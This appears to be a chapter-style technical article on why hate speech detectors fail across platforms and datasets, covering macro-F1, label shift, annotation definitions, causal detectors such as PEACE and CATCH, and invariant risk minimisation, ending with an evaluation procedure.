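A hate speech detector labels a post hateful or harmless. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a post as hateful if it promotes violence against people, or attacks or threatens them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender. It classifies insults and swearing unrelated to such a characteristic as offensive rather than hateful.

Accuracy is a poor measure when hateful posts are rare, since a detector that flags nothing will be right almost every time. Most studies therefore report macro-F1. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two:

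**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).**

The same calculation for the harmless class gives a second F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A perfect detector scores 1. If a quarter of the posts are hateful, a detector that flags nothing scores 0.43, and one that labels each post by coin toss scores 0.47.

### The size of the failure

Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*, trained detectors on one platform at a time and tested each one on four. One detector was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on messages from banned Reddit communities. Its macro-F1 scores were as follows.

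| Trained on | Gab | Reddit | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Reddit | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Twitter | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| YouTube | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The average score is 0.89 on the training platform and 0.61 on other platforms. After training on Reddit, HateBERT was nearly perfect there but little better than chance on Gab and Twitter. Four other detectors showed the same drop, scoring 0.90 to 0.95 on Reddit and 0.43 to 0.56 on Gab and Twitter.

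This experiment uses one dataset per platform, so the fall could come from the platform or from the way researchers built the dataset. The way a dataset is built can be enough to cause a fall. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) collected 13 datasets and kept only the tweets. After training on one dataset of sexist tweets, the BERTweet model scored 0.87 on new tweets from that dataset and 0.52 on another dataset that is also mainly about sexism.

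For the model with the best overall average, training on all the datasets together gave an average macro-F1 of 0.71 across the test sets, compared with 0.61 after training on the best single dataset. A mixture of the same size as that single dataset reached 0.64, so variety helped as well as quantity. However, the mixtures included training tweets from the datasets used for testing, so these averages do not measure performance on an unseen dataset.

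Hate speech detectors seem to transfer less well than detectors for related categories, such as toxic or offensive language. Paula Fortuna and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2021 after comparing many datasets, according to *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023). Toxic and offensive language often depends on particular words, which detectors can recognise on any platform.

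### Large language models

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that large language models do not avoid the problem, even though they can classify posts from an instruction alone, without any hate speech training data. It cites one evaluation in which smaller trained models beat prompted ones on most of 16 text classification datasets, and another in which moderation systems built on language models often disagreed with each other.

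*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. It combines 36 English datasets and uses nine of them for testing, with 17 tasks in all. Some tasks ask whether a post is hateful, and others ask for the type of hate or for a politer rewrite. The paper compares three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model: one with no extra training, one trained on every dataset except the one under test, and one trained on all of them. The first row below gives each version's average over all tasks, and the second gives its average over the five tasks that ask only whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive.

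| Average score | No extra training | Test dataset left out | Test dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Five basic yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

On the basic question, leaving the test dataset out of training lowers the score by 5 points, far less than the 28 points that HateBERT lost on average between platforms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the 36 datasets come from Twitter, so a model tested on a left-out dataset has usually been trained on others from the same platform. Some datasets also share material. According to Bourgeade and colleagues, most of the tweets about women in one of the nine test datasets came from earlier collections of misogynistic tweets, and one of those collections appears to be another of the nine.

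OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which received only instructions, averaged 55.3 over the 17 tasks and 74.6 over the five basic ones, where its scores ranged from 66.8 to 89.7 across datasets. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested models on memes and the accompanying posts from 4chan, X and the Chinese platform Weibo. Google's Gemini-3 was usually right when it flagged something but missed much of the hate on X and Weibo. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, did best on all three platforms. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but they still need the definition of hate that the labels follow.

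### Who the hate is aimed at

Platforms differ in which groups their users attack. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues cite studies that found more hate about gender on YouTube and Reddit, and more about race on Twitter and Gab. A detector trained on only one kind may miss the other almost entirely. When Bourgeade and colleagues trained HateBERT on tweets attacking women, it scored 0.47 on a test of racist tweets, compared with 0.86 after training on racist ones. About 15 per cent of the posts in that dataset are racist, so a detector that flags nothing would score 0.46, almost the same as the one trained on misogyny.

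Tonneau and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary tweets. They randomly sampled tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had annotators label 240,000 of them. Detectors did better in samples where the attacked groups resembled those in published datasets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Performance was not significantly related to the amount of published training data. With only 12 samples, other explanations are possible. India, for instance, had the highest score but also the largest share of hateful tweets, which makes a high score easier to achieve on their measure.

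### Explicit and coded hate

*PEACE* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) suggests that strict moderation leads users towards sarcasm and other subtle forms of hate, while lenient moderation leaves more of it explicit. Coded hate is hard to detect for models trained on explicit examples. For example, one post quoted by Bourgeade and colleagues talks of oiling deer rifles to keep down the "vermin". Annotators understood it as a call to shoot immigrants, but it contains no slur and does not mention immigrants.

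Bourgeade and colleagues tested the language model T5 on 6,196 such posts. After training on all eight of their datasets, it recognised 32 to 54 per cent of the posts, depending on the group attacked. A similar model trained on the collection of coded hate itself recognised 84 to 97 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap if the second model had already seen some of the test posts. All the test posts were also hateful, so a model could score well by flagging more posts of all kinds.

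### Slurs and swear words

Many detectors rely on words that often occur in hateful posts, even when people use those words in other ways. Antypas and Camacho-Collados describe a detector that classified a friendly birthday greeting as sexist because it contained two crude words for women. The detector's training posts were collected by searching for words from lists of hateful terms. A detector trained on all the datasets in their study classified the greeting correctly.

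How well a swear word predicts hate speech depends on how common other offensive posts are. In Tonneau and colleagues' samples, offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Suppose a swear word appears in half of the tweets of each type and in no others. The chance that a tweet containing it is hateful is then 1/3.5, or 29 per cent, in French and 1/20, or 5 per cent, in Portuguese. The word is an unstable feature even though it appears in the same share of hateful tweets in both languages. In practice, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector rated most hateful in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

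### The share of hateful posts

In the data of Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 26.5 per cent of Twitter posts and 75.5 per cent of Gab posts are hateful. Suppose that hateful posts read the same on both platforms, and harmless posts do too. This is label shift, and the correction described earlier multiplies the odds by

**(0.755 / 0.245) ÷ (0.265 / 0.735) ≈ 8.5.**

A post with a 50 per cent chance of being hateful on Twitter (odds of 1 to 1) has about a 90 per cent chance on Gab (odds of 8.5 to 1). A detector trained on Twitter would leave many such posts unflagged on Gab unless someone adjusted its threshold.

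These percentages describe the datasets, not the platforms. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues used a different Gab dataset, in which only 24.2 per cent of posts are hateful. In Tonneau and colleagues' random samples, an average of 0.7 per cent of posts were hateful. The same correction lowers a 50 per cent chance that a post in the Twitter dataset is hateful to about 2 per cent for a random tweet.

The proportion of hateful posts also affects a detector's scores. A detector that flags 80 per cent of hateful posts and 20 per cent of harmless ones on every platform would have a macro-F1 of 0.80 when half the posts are hateful and 0.47 when 0.7 per cent are. The score falls because only 2.7 per cent of the posts the detector flags are then hateful. Tonneau and colleagues use average precision instead, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. It averaged 40 per cent on published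 datasets and 9.4 per cent on their random tweets. Part of that fall reflects the rarity of hate, since a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts. Still, to catch more than 80 per cent of hateful tweets with the best public detectors, people would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets.

Differences in the proportion of hateful posts cannot explain all the failures between platforms. The Reddit and Twitter datasets have almost the same proportion, 28.4 and 26.5 per cent, yet HateBERT's score fell from 0.98 to 0.51 between them. The Twitter and Gab datasets have different proportions, but they come from a single annotation project, which makes a difference in definitions less likely. If only the proportions changed, HateBERT would flag the same fraction of hateful posts on both platforms, and the same fraction of harmless ones. A model with a macro-F1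 of 0.86 on Twitter would then score at least 0.70 on Gab, and one with 0.89 on Gab would score at least 0.75 on Twitter. The actual score was 0.63 in both directions, so the posts within each class must differ too, or the annotators must have judged them differently.

### How researchers choose posts

Hate is rare, so collecting enough examples by annotating random posts is expensive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that fewer than 3 per cent of Twitter posts are hateful, and that many researchers therefore search for words on a fixed list. The resulting dataset contains a larger share of hateful posts but misses those that use none of the listed words. Several of the datasets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados used began with keyword searches. One includes tweets that contain the phrase "Call me sexist, but", and another began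 with a search for the names of candidates in the 2020 US election.

A detector can fail on a new dataset because the two research teams searched for different words when collecting posts, even if users of both platforms write the same way. Adding data from another platform may therefore bring less variety to the training data than adding a second dataset collected differently from the same platform.

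### Definitions and annotators

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of five social media companies. All five prohibit attacks on people because of certain characteristics, but the details differ. For example, the quoted passages from X's policy include caste, age and disease, while those from Reddit's refer to marginalised or vulnerable groups.

Research datasets follow different guidelines, and these differences can change a large share of the labels. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech. Such attacks made up as much as 66 per cent of the hate in their German sample. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues use eight categories, ranging from race to social class, and politics is not among them. A detector that follows those categories perfectly could therefore miss most of what Tonneau and colleagues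 call hate speech in German.

In datasets that record only misogyny, a racist post is labeled harmless. Bourgeade and colleagues warn that combining them with general hate speech datasets gives a detector contradictory examples. Edman and colleagues found a similar conflict in tasks where a model must decide whether a post is aimed at someone. In one dataset, only attacks on an individual count, while in others attacks on groups count too. On a pair of tasks that includes this decision, their model scored 80.0 after training on the individual-only dataset and 29.3 after training without it. The untrained model scored 33.3, so training on the other datasets had made it slightly worse.

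Annotators who follow the same guidelines can also disagree. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, points out that what counts as hate depends on context and that annotators perceive it differently. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on 93.4 per cent of tweets, partly because most tweets were plainly harmless. The annotators were more likely to disagree on the hateful tweets that detectors missed than on others.

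### Does the text cause the label?

As with handwritten digits, the causal direction and whether these changes satisfy Bühlmann's conditions both depend on what the label records. If the label records an annotator's judgement, the text causes the label, but if it records the writer's intent, the label causes the text.

| What differs between platforms | Text causes the label | Intent causes the text |
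|---|---|---|
| Attacked groups or style | Conditions can hold | P(X given Y) changes, so correcting the proportions is not enough |
| Keywords used to select posts | Conditions can hold | P(X given Y) changes, so correcting the proportions is not enough |
| Only the proportions, with each class reading the same | Conditions fail | Label shift, which one can correct |
| Definition of hate | Conditions fail | The labels no longer record the same thing |

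An ambiguous joke about immigrants shows why the first row differs between the two readings. Suppose a tenth of the posts on each of two platforms come from hostile users. On a strictly moderated platform, this joke makes up 20 per cent of hostile users' posts, because they avoid open abuse. On a lenient platform it makes up 2 per cent. Among other users it makes up 2 per cent on both. The chance that someone who posts the joke is hostile is then 53 per cent on the strict platform and 10 per cent on the lenient one. If the label records intent, the correct prediction for the same words therefore differs between the platforms. If it instead records the judgement of annotators who see only the words and follow the same rules, they would judge the joke alike on both platforms, so the relationship between text and label would be stable.

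Just as one hospital can give higher doses without violating the conditions, a platform can have more hateful posts, provided that annotators judge a given text the same way. The third row applies when researchers select posts by their labels. For instance, if they discard harmless posts until the classes are equal, the same text becomes more likely to have a hateful label. The conditions then fail, but the correction for label shift still works.

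The first reading fits most existing datasets better, because annotators labeled the posts by reading them. Girón and colleagues point out that intent is rarely observable, so practical definitions depend on how people would reasonably understand a post. As with image labels, the relationship between a post and its label is then stable wherever annotators follow the same rules and have the same information as the detector. If so, a detector that fails on new groups or styles has learned that relationship from too narrow a set of posts. More varied training data may help more than discarding features, which is consistent with the gains Antypas and Camacho-Collados got by mixing datasets.

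The first reading becomes less accurate when annotators know things that the detector does not, such as the conversation around a reply or whether the writer belongs to the group that a slur describes. This information is a direct cause of the label, but the detector's features leave it out. If people quote slurs or use them among friends more often on one platform than on another, the same text will differ in meaning between the two. Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the tweets labelled harmless but rated most hateful by detectors were replies, and judged that some may have been hateful in their original context.

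*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of the second reading. In its causal model, the writer's motivation, the attacked group and the style produce the text. The platform and its wider setting, including its moderation policies and users, influence all of these and the label. The paper adds a "true" motivation that causes the label and does not depend on the setting, and describes it as the stable feature a detector should recover. But the setting still acts directly on the label. Two texts written with the same true motivation could therefore get different labels on different platforms, so even a detector that recovered this motivation perfectly would not satisfy Bühlmann's conditions.

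## Hate speech detectors built on causal claims

Overlapping teams at Arizona State University have designed four hate speech detectors around causal ideas: PEACE (2023), CATCH and HATE-WATCH (both 2024), and CADET (2026). The papers on the first three cite Bühlmann to support the claim that causal features survive a change of platform. These three detectors score somewhat higher than ordinary ones on unfamiliar platforms, but none of the three papers tests whether the relationship between features and label is stable across platforms, which is the subject of Bühlmann's results.

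### PEACE: sentiment and aggression as cues

Sheth and colleagues based PEACE on the idea that hateful posts are negative and aggressive wherever they appear. The detector contains three copies of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Two of them had already learned to recognise sentiment and aggression from large numbers of social media posts, and they stay frozen while the third learns to detect hate. PEACE processes a post in four steps:

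1. Each frozen model gives every word a weight, which reflects how much attention the model pays to that word.
2. A small network combines the two sets of weights into one weight per word.
3. PEACE multiplies the third model's vector for each word by that word's weight.
4. It classifies the post from just one of these vectors, which belongs to a marker that summarises the whole post.

If the software follows these steps exactly, the cues can have little influence on the prediction. Only the marker's vector reaches the classifier, so the frozen models affect the prediction only through a single number, which rescales that vector but keeps its components in the same proportions.

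PEACE nevertheless scored well. Sheth and colleagues trained it on one of five datasets at a time and tested it on all five. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.70 on the four unseen datasets, compared with 0.64 for HateBERT. Removing the cues lowered the scores by 5 to 13 per cent, and aggression usually helped more than sentiment. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to detecting aggression being very similar to detecting hate. If so, the frozen aggression model may help simply because it has learned from additional labelled posts. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary RoBERTa on the same sentiment and aggression data first, and then on hate speech.

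The detector made more mistakes on merely offensive posts about migrants and LGBTQ people than on posts that called for violence. Sheth and colleagues point out that the offensive posts were subtler, which makes sentiment and aggression less useful. They also expect more subtle hate on strictly moderated platforms, so aggression should be an unstable feature.

Suppose that 25 per cent of posts are hateful on each of two platforms, and that aggressive wording appears in 80 per cent of explicit hate, 20 per cent of subtle hate and 10 per cent of harmless posts. On the first platform, 90 per cent of the hate is explicit, so an aggressive post has a 71 per cent chance of being hateful. On the second, only 10 per cent is explicit, and the chance falls to 46 per cent. Aggressive wording may well be one cause of annotators labelling a post hateful, but it is not the only one, and the relationship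 between a label and only some of its causes need not be invariant across platforms.

### CATCH: separating hate from the group attacked

CATCH starts from the observation that platforms differ in which groups their users attack. It uses RoBERTa to turn each post into a vector, from which it computes two parts. One is supposed to identify the attacked group, such as a race or a religion. The other, which Sheth and colleagues call causal, is supposed to contain whatever makes a post hateful regardless of the group. CATCH predicts the hate label from the causal part alone. During training, a second language model must reconstruct the post from both parts, which discourages CATCH from discarding information.

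The training objective does not penalise the causal part for containing information about the attacked group. It rewards the other part for identifying the group correctly, but with the published settings this reward has a weight of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1/40,000 of the weight on predicting hate. So small a term seems unlikely to separate the two kinds of information.

CATCH had the highest score in 11 of 12 pairings of a training platform with a different test platform, but its scores were still much lower on platforms it wasn't trained on. After training on Reddit, it scored 0.86 on Reddit, 0.76 on YouTube, 0.60 on Twitter and 0.58 on Gab.

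Sheth and colleagues also compared CATCH with GPT-4, which is now mainly of historical interest. They gave GPT-4 a few labelled posts from the test platform and asked it whether each new post was hateful, without defining hate.

| Macro-F1 | Gab | Reddit | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| CATCH, average after training on other platforms | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

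GPT-4 and CATCH each outperformed the other on two platforms. GPT-4 had seen examples from the platform being tested, while CATCH was trained on a thousand or more labelled posts from another platform, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of causal separation.

### HATE-WATCH: the same separation without group labels

Few datasets record which group a post attacks, so HATE-WATCH, the detector in *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024), uses a classifier to predict the group. It keeps the two-part design of CATCH. Training moves the representations of two posts closer together if the classifier assigns them to the same group, and further apart if it assigns them to different groups.

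To limit the damage from wrong guesses, each post has a confidence weight,

**w = 1 − H / log C,**

where C is the number of groups and H is the entropy of the guess, a measure of its uncertainty. The weight is 0 if all groups seem equally likely and 1 if the classifier is certain. HATE-WATCH uses a post for the pulling and pushing only if w is at least 0.95. With eight groups, and the remaining probability spread evenly, this means the classifier must be about 98.6 per cent sure.

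Confident guesses can still be wrong, because the objective rewards groups that are consistent and well separated, and such groups could reflect a post's topic or length just as easily as the people the post attacks.

The table compares the three detectors with HateBERT, using averages calculated from the published scores. The papers use different datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

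| Detector | Training platform | New platforms | HateBERT, training platform | HateBERT, new platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEACE | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| HATE-WATCH | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

All three detectors beat HateBERT by about 0.05 on new platforms. In its own paper, HATE-WATCH averages 0.66 overall and PEACE 0.65, but these figures include tests on the training platform. On new platforms alone, the averages are 0.60 and 0.58. The paper's average of 0.18 for CATCH is meaningless because it counts 12 missing results as zeros. In the four tests with results for both, CATCH averaged 0.71 and HATE-WATCH 0.69.

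### CADET: flipping the style

CADET addresses a different shift, between explicit and subtle hate. Zhao and colleagues divide the representation of a post into four parts: the writer's motivation, the attacked group, the style and the context. CADET predicts the hate label from the motivation part. Other terms in the objective penalise overlap between the parts and information about the context in the first three.

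CADET also flips the style part from explicit to subtle, or the reverse, and penalises any resulting change in the hate prediction. The idea resembles counterfactual invariance, but the published equations do not achieve it. They compute the prediction from the motivation part, which the flip leaves unchanged, so the penalty is always zero.

Removing this penalty nevertheless lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one experiment. The software may include a step that is missing from the equations, such as generating a new post and encoding it again. Chance differences between training runs may also be large, since removing this penalty and six others together lowered F1 only to 0.89.

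Zhao and colleagues trained CADET on one style of hate speech, explicit or subtle, and tested it on the other within each of four datasets. They report that CADET averaged a macro-F1 of 0.81 when trained on explicit hate and tested on subtle hate, compared with 0.70 for HATE-WATCH, the best earlier detector. None of these tests holds out a platform, so they don't show how CADET would perform on a new one. In one of the datasets, "explicit" means only that a post contains a slur or a similar term.

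The scores are also hard to interpret. In one test, BERT has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.69, which makes sense only if the scores are for the hateful class and the detector flags nearly everything. If they were averages over both classes, a recall of 1.00 would mean almost no mistakes in either class, so precision would normally be close to 1 too. The detector's true macro-F1 would be about 0.41, but the table gives 0.82.

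A similar problem affects CADET's best result, an F1 of 0.99 (0.90 in the paper's text) on the AbuseEval dataset after training on subtle hate. When Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the objective, recall ranged from 0.54 to 1.00, but precision stayed at 0.97 or 0.98. Precision would stay this steady if about 98 per cent of the test posts were hateful, and a detector that flagged every post would then also score 0.99.

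In a further test, GPT-4 rewrote explicit hate as subtle hate, and people checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. On the 375 that passed, CADET scored 0.76 and HATE-WATCH 0.68. Zhao and colleagues also produced harmless rewrites but left them out of the scoring, so CADET's higher score may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag posts.

### From the citation to the theorem

In the PEACE paper, Sheth and colleagues cite Bühlmann for the claim that "causal cues are immune to distribution shifts". The CATCH paper cites him for a weaker claim, that causal relationships are generally invariant and can help a model generalise. His results support such claims only under conditions that these detectors do not meet.

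| What the results require | What the detectors do |
|---|---|
| The predictor uses all the direct causes of the label and no unstable features | PEACE adds two cues to a model that still reads every word. CATCH and HATE-WATCH assume that their causal part is free of unstable features |
| The platform does not act directly on the label, and the label mechanism is the same everywhere | The datasets use different definitions of hate, and CADET's causal graph lets the context act on the label |
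| Data from several environments, if the causes are unknown | Each detector learns from one dataset at a time, or from one style |
| A test of whether the label has the same distribution given the chosen features | Plots of whether representations from different platforms overlap |

The second condition clearly fails in the HATE-WATCH experiments. In the data from X, the "hateful" label covers offensive posts even if they attack no protected group, and in the Reddit data it covers anything denigrating.

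The third condition is not met either. PEACE treats each dataset as a single source, even one that combines posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. CATCH assumes from the start that the attacked group varies between platforms and that the rest of the representation does not. This may be reasonable, but data from one platform cannot confirm it.

Sheth and colleagues look for invariance after training. They take posts from several platforms, reduce the causal part of each post to a point in two dimensions, and check whether points from different platforms overlap. The points overlap more for CATCH than for HateBERT or PEACE, and Sheth and colleagues interpret this as evidence of invariant features.

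However, overlap concerns the distribution of the representation, while Bühlmann's condition concerns the distribution of the label given the representation. Two platforms' points could overlap perfectly even if points in the same region were labeled hateful on one platform and harmless on the other.

Perfect overlap would even be harmful here. As in the pneumonia example, it would force CATCH to flag the same share of posts on Twitter and Gab, although the share that is hateful differs greatly between them. Its error rate, averaged over the two platforms, would then be at least 24.5 per cent.

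A better test needs only one platform. It would treat the attacked groups as environments and check whether posts with similar causal parts are equally likely to be hateful whichever group they mention. This requires recording the group for harmless posts too, because otherwise the split depends on the label and is invalid.

### What the scores still show

The gains on new platforms are useful even if the causal explanation is wrong, because a moderation team without labelled data cares whether a detector works. Three papers report similar improvements over HateBERT.

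Several ordinary explanations fit these results. PEACE benefits from the data that trained its two frozen models. CATCH uses labels for the attacked group, which HateBERT does not receive. Both CATCH and HATE-WATCH compress the representation and reconstruct the text, which may keep them from overfitting the training platform. They score 0.05 to 0.08 below HateBERT on that platform, as one would expect from stronger regularisation of any kind.

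Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the YouTube dataset has only 1,026 posts. If a fifth of them formed the test set, an accuracy of 70 per cent would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Two further experiments would help distinguish between these explanations. One is to give CATCH randomly shuffled group labels. If its scores stayed the same, separating out the attacked group could not be the reason for the improvement. The other is to train an ordinary detector on several separately labelled platforms at once, which none of the three papers does. Mixing datasets helped in the study by Antypas and Camacho-Collados, and it may help more than a new architecture.

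### Invariant risk minimisation on toxic comments

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Madras and colleagues compared environments directly, using the Civil Comments collection, whose comments are labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. For each of four identities, they built two training environments and a test environment. In each environment, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the identity.

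Mentioning the identity matched the toxic label in 80 per cent of comments in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment. Adragna and colleagues turned each comment into a vector with a frozen language model and trained a linear classifier on the vectors, using either pooled training or IRM.

| Accuracy (%) | Pooled, training environments | IRM, training environments | Pooled, test | IRM, test |
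|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

After the reversal, IRM was 5 to 10 points more accurate for three of the four identities. It still fell far short of the 80 per cent that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a classifier that ignores the identity completely. For these three identities, IRM is more accurate overall only if more than 32, 30 and 54 per cent of future comments, respectively, resemble the reversed test.

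IRM also narrowed the gap in error rates between comments that mentioned a given identity and comments that did not. Adragna and colleagues compared the rates of false alarms and missed toxic comments in the two groups. For the Black identity, the average gap was 50 points with pooled training and 30 with IRM.

To check that IRM was avoiding the shortcut, the researchers gave both classifiers an extra input indicating whether each comment mentioned the identity. Test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points with pooled training and by 2 to 6 points with IRM.

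To find out what IRM was using instead, they represented each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The sum tends to be larger for longer comments, while the average contains almost no information about length. With sums, IRM scored 62.3 per cent in the test environment. With averages, it scored 50 per cent in every environment, the same as guessing, while pooled training fell to 12 per cent in the test environment.

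The stable feature was therefore probably the length of the comment. Length does not make a comment toxic, and Adragna and colleagues warn that length might not predict toxicity on Twitter, where posts have a length limit. Their result illustrates how a feature can be invariant across the training environments without being a cause. Training on more varied environments, including a platform with short posts, could have exposed the problem.

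The accuracy figures are also biased upward, because Adragna and colleagues chose each method's settings from 50 combinations, partly by accuracy in the test environment.

### Partial invariance

A feature can be useful on some platforms and misleading on others. For example, members of an ethnic community may use a word among themselves that would be an insult elsewhere. IRM would discard the word because its meaning varies. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) proposes sorting environments into similar groups and requiring invariance only within each group.

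They tested this on simulated data with 24 environments, in which a single number has to separate two classes. In one setting, the classes centre on 1 and 2 in the first environment, 2 and 3 in the second, and so on, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best threshold for the first environment is 1.5, but in every other environment it puts both classes on the same side. Any single threshold is therefore wrong about 48 per cent of the time on average. With a separate threshold for each pair of neighbouring environments, the error falls to 25 per cent, and with one for each environment, it is almost zero.

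In the 2021 paper, Choraria and colleagues mention toxic comments only as a possible application. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to group real environments or decide which group a new post belongs to.

In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023) predicted the prices of houses built between 1970 and 2010 from data on older houses, with each decade as an environment.

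| Method and training data | Average squared error | Worst decade |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM, 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Pooled, 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM, 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Dropping the oldest houses helped both methods. IRM then had almost the same average error as pooled training but a lower error in the worst decade. In a second test, on labelling terms in scientific papers, the best version of partial invariance reached 81.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 for pooled training and 79.5 for IRM. The standard deviations were around 1 point, so this gain may be due to chance.

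More recent work has focused on the IRM penalty and on planted shortcuts. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that the usual penalty can overfit to a small number of environments, and extends it to simulate more varied ones. Grunenwald and colleagues, whose own experiments did not involve hate speech, cite a 2021 study that tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and helped more when researchers built the environments around a known bias. Platforms are also natural environments, so people building hate speech detectors should not expect the large gains seen with planted shortcuts.

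### A procedure for three or more platforms

Anyone with labelled posts from at least three platforms can test for stability instead of assuming it. The following steps combine the methods above with the earlier advice on fair comparisons.

1. **Align the definitions.** Write one definition of hate and relabel a few hundred posts from every platform under it, as recommended earlier. Convert or drop the original categories that do not fit. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* gives an example of when to drop one. Its first dataset distinguishes insults aimed at someone from general swearing. The second came from a search for identity terms and contained no real examples of general swearing, so the study left that distinction out.

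2. **Correct the class proportions where the sampling distorted them.** If a research team discarded harmless posts to balance the classes, give the remaining harmless posts more weight. For example, if 2 per cent of the original posts were hateful and the dataset is half hateful, each harmless post should count 49 times as much as a hateful one. If a platform simply has more hateful posts and annotators judge the same text alike everywhere, no correction is needed.

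3. **Test stability.** Train a pooled detector and apply it to posts that it has not seen. Take the posts that it considers 40 to 60 per cent likely to be hateful, and compare the share that really are hateful on each platform. Repeat this for other ranges, and for posts that contain slurs or mention particular groups. With 100 posts per platform in a range, differences of up to about 14 percentage points can easily arise by chance. A larger difference suggests that the detector relies on an unstable feature or that the definitions still differ.

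4. **Fit a pooled detector and an invariant one.** Give both the same language model, data and tuning effort. If the platforms fall into clear groups, such as strictly and loosely moderated ones, partial invariance is also worth trying. It needs at least two platforms in each group.

5. **Hold out each platform in turn.** Three platforms are barely enough, because an invariant method needs the remaining two for training, which leaves none for choosing settings. The builder must either choose settings on posts held back from the two training platforms, with the drawback described earlier, or find a fourth platform.

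6. **Label a small sample from the new platform.** Because hate is so rare, random posts are an inefficient way to choose between the two detectors. It is better to label posts on which they disagree. If one of them is right about 120 out of 200 such posts, chance is an unlikely explanation. Count missed hate and false alarms separately, since they may not be equally harmful. A random sample is still necessary for estimating how common hate is and setting the threshold.

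The detectors' mistakes in the last step are worth rechecking, because some will be errors in the labels. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026), model limitations caused nearly 60 per cent of the inconsistencies, and labelling errors caused about a fifth.

The new labels can also improve the chosen detector, but training on them alone may make it worse on the old platforms. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* measured this effect in three languages when adapting a detector to a new dataset. Training only on a few new posts reduced performance on the original dataset four to nine times as much as training on old and new posts together. A builder who still needs the detector on the old platforms should keep posts from those platforms in the training data.
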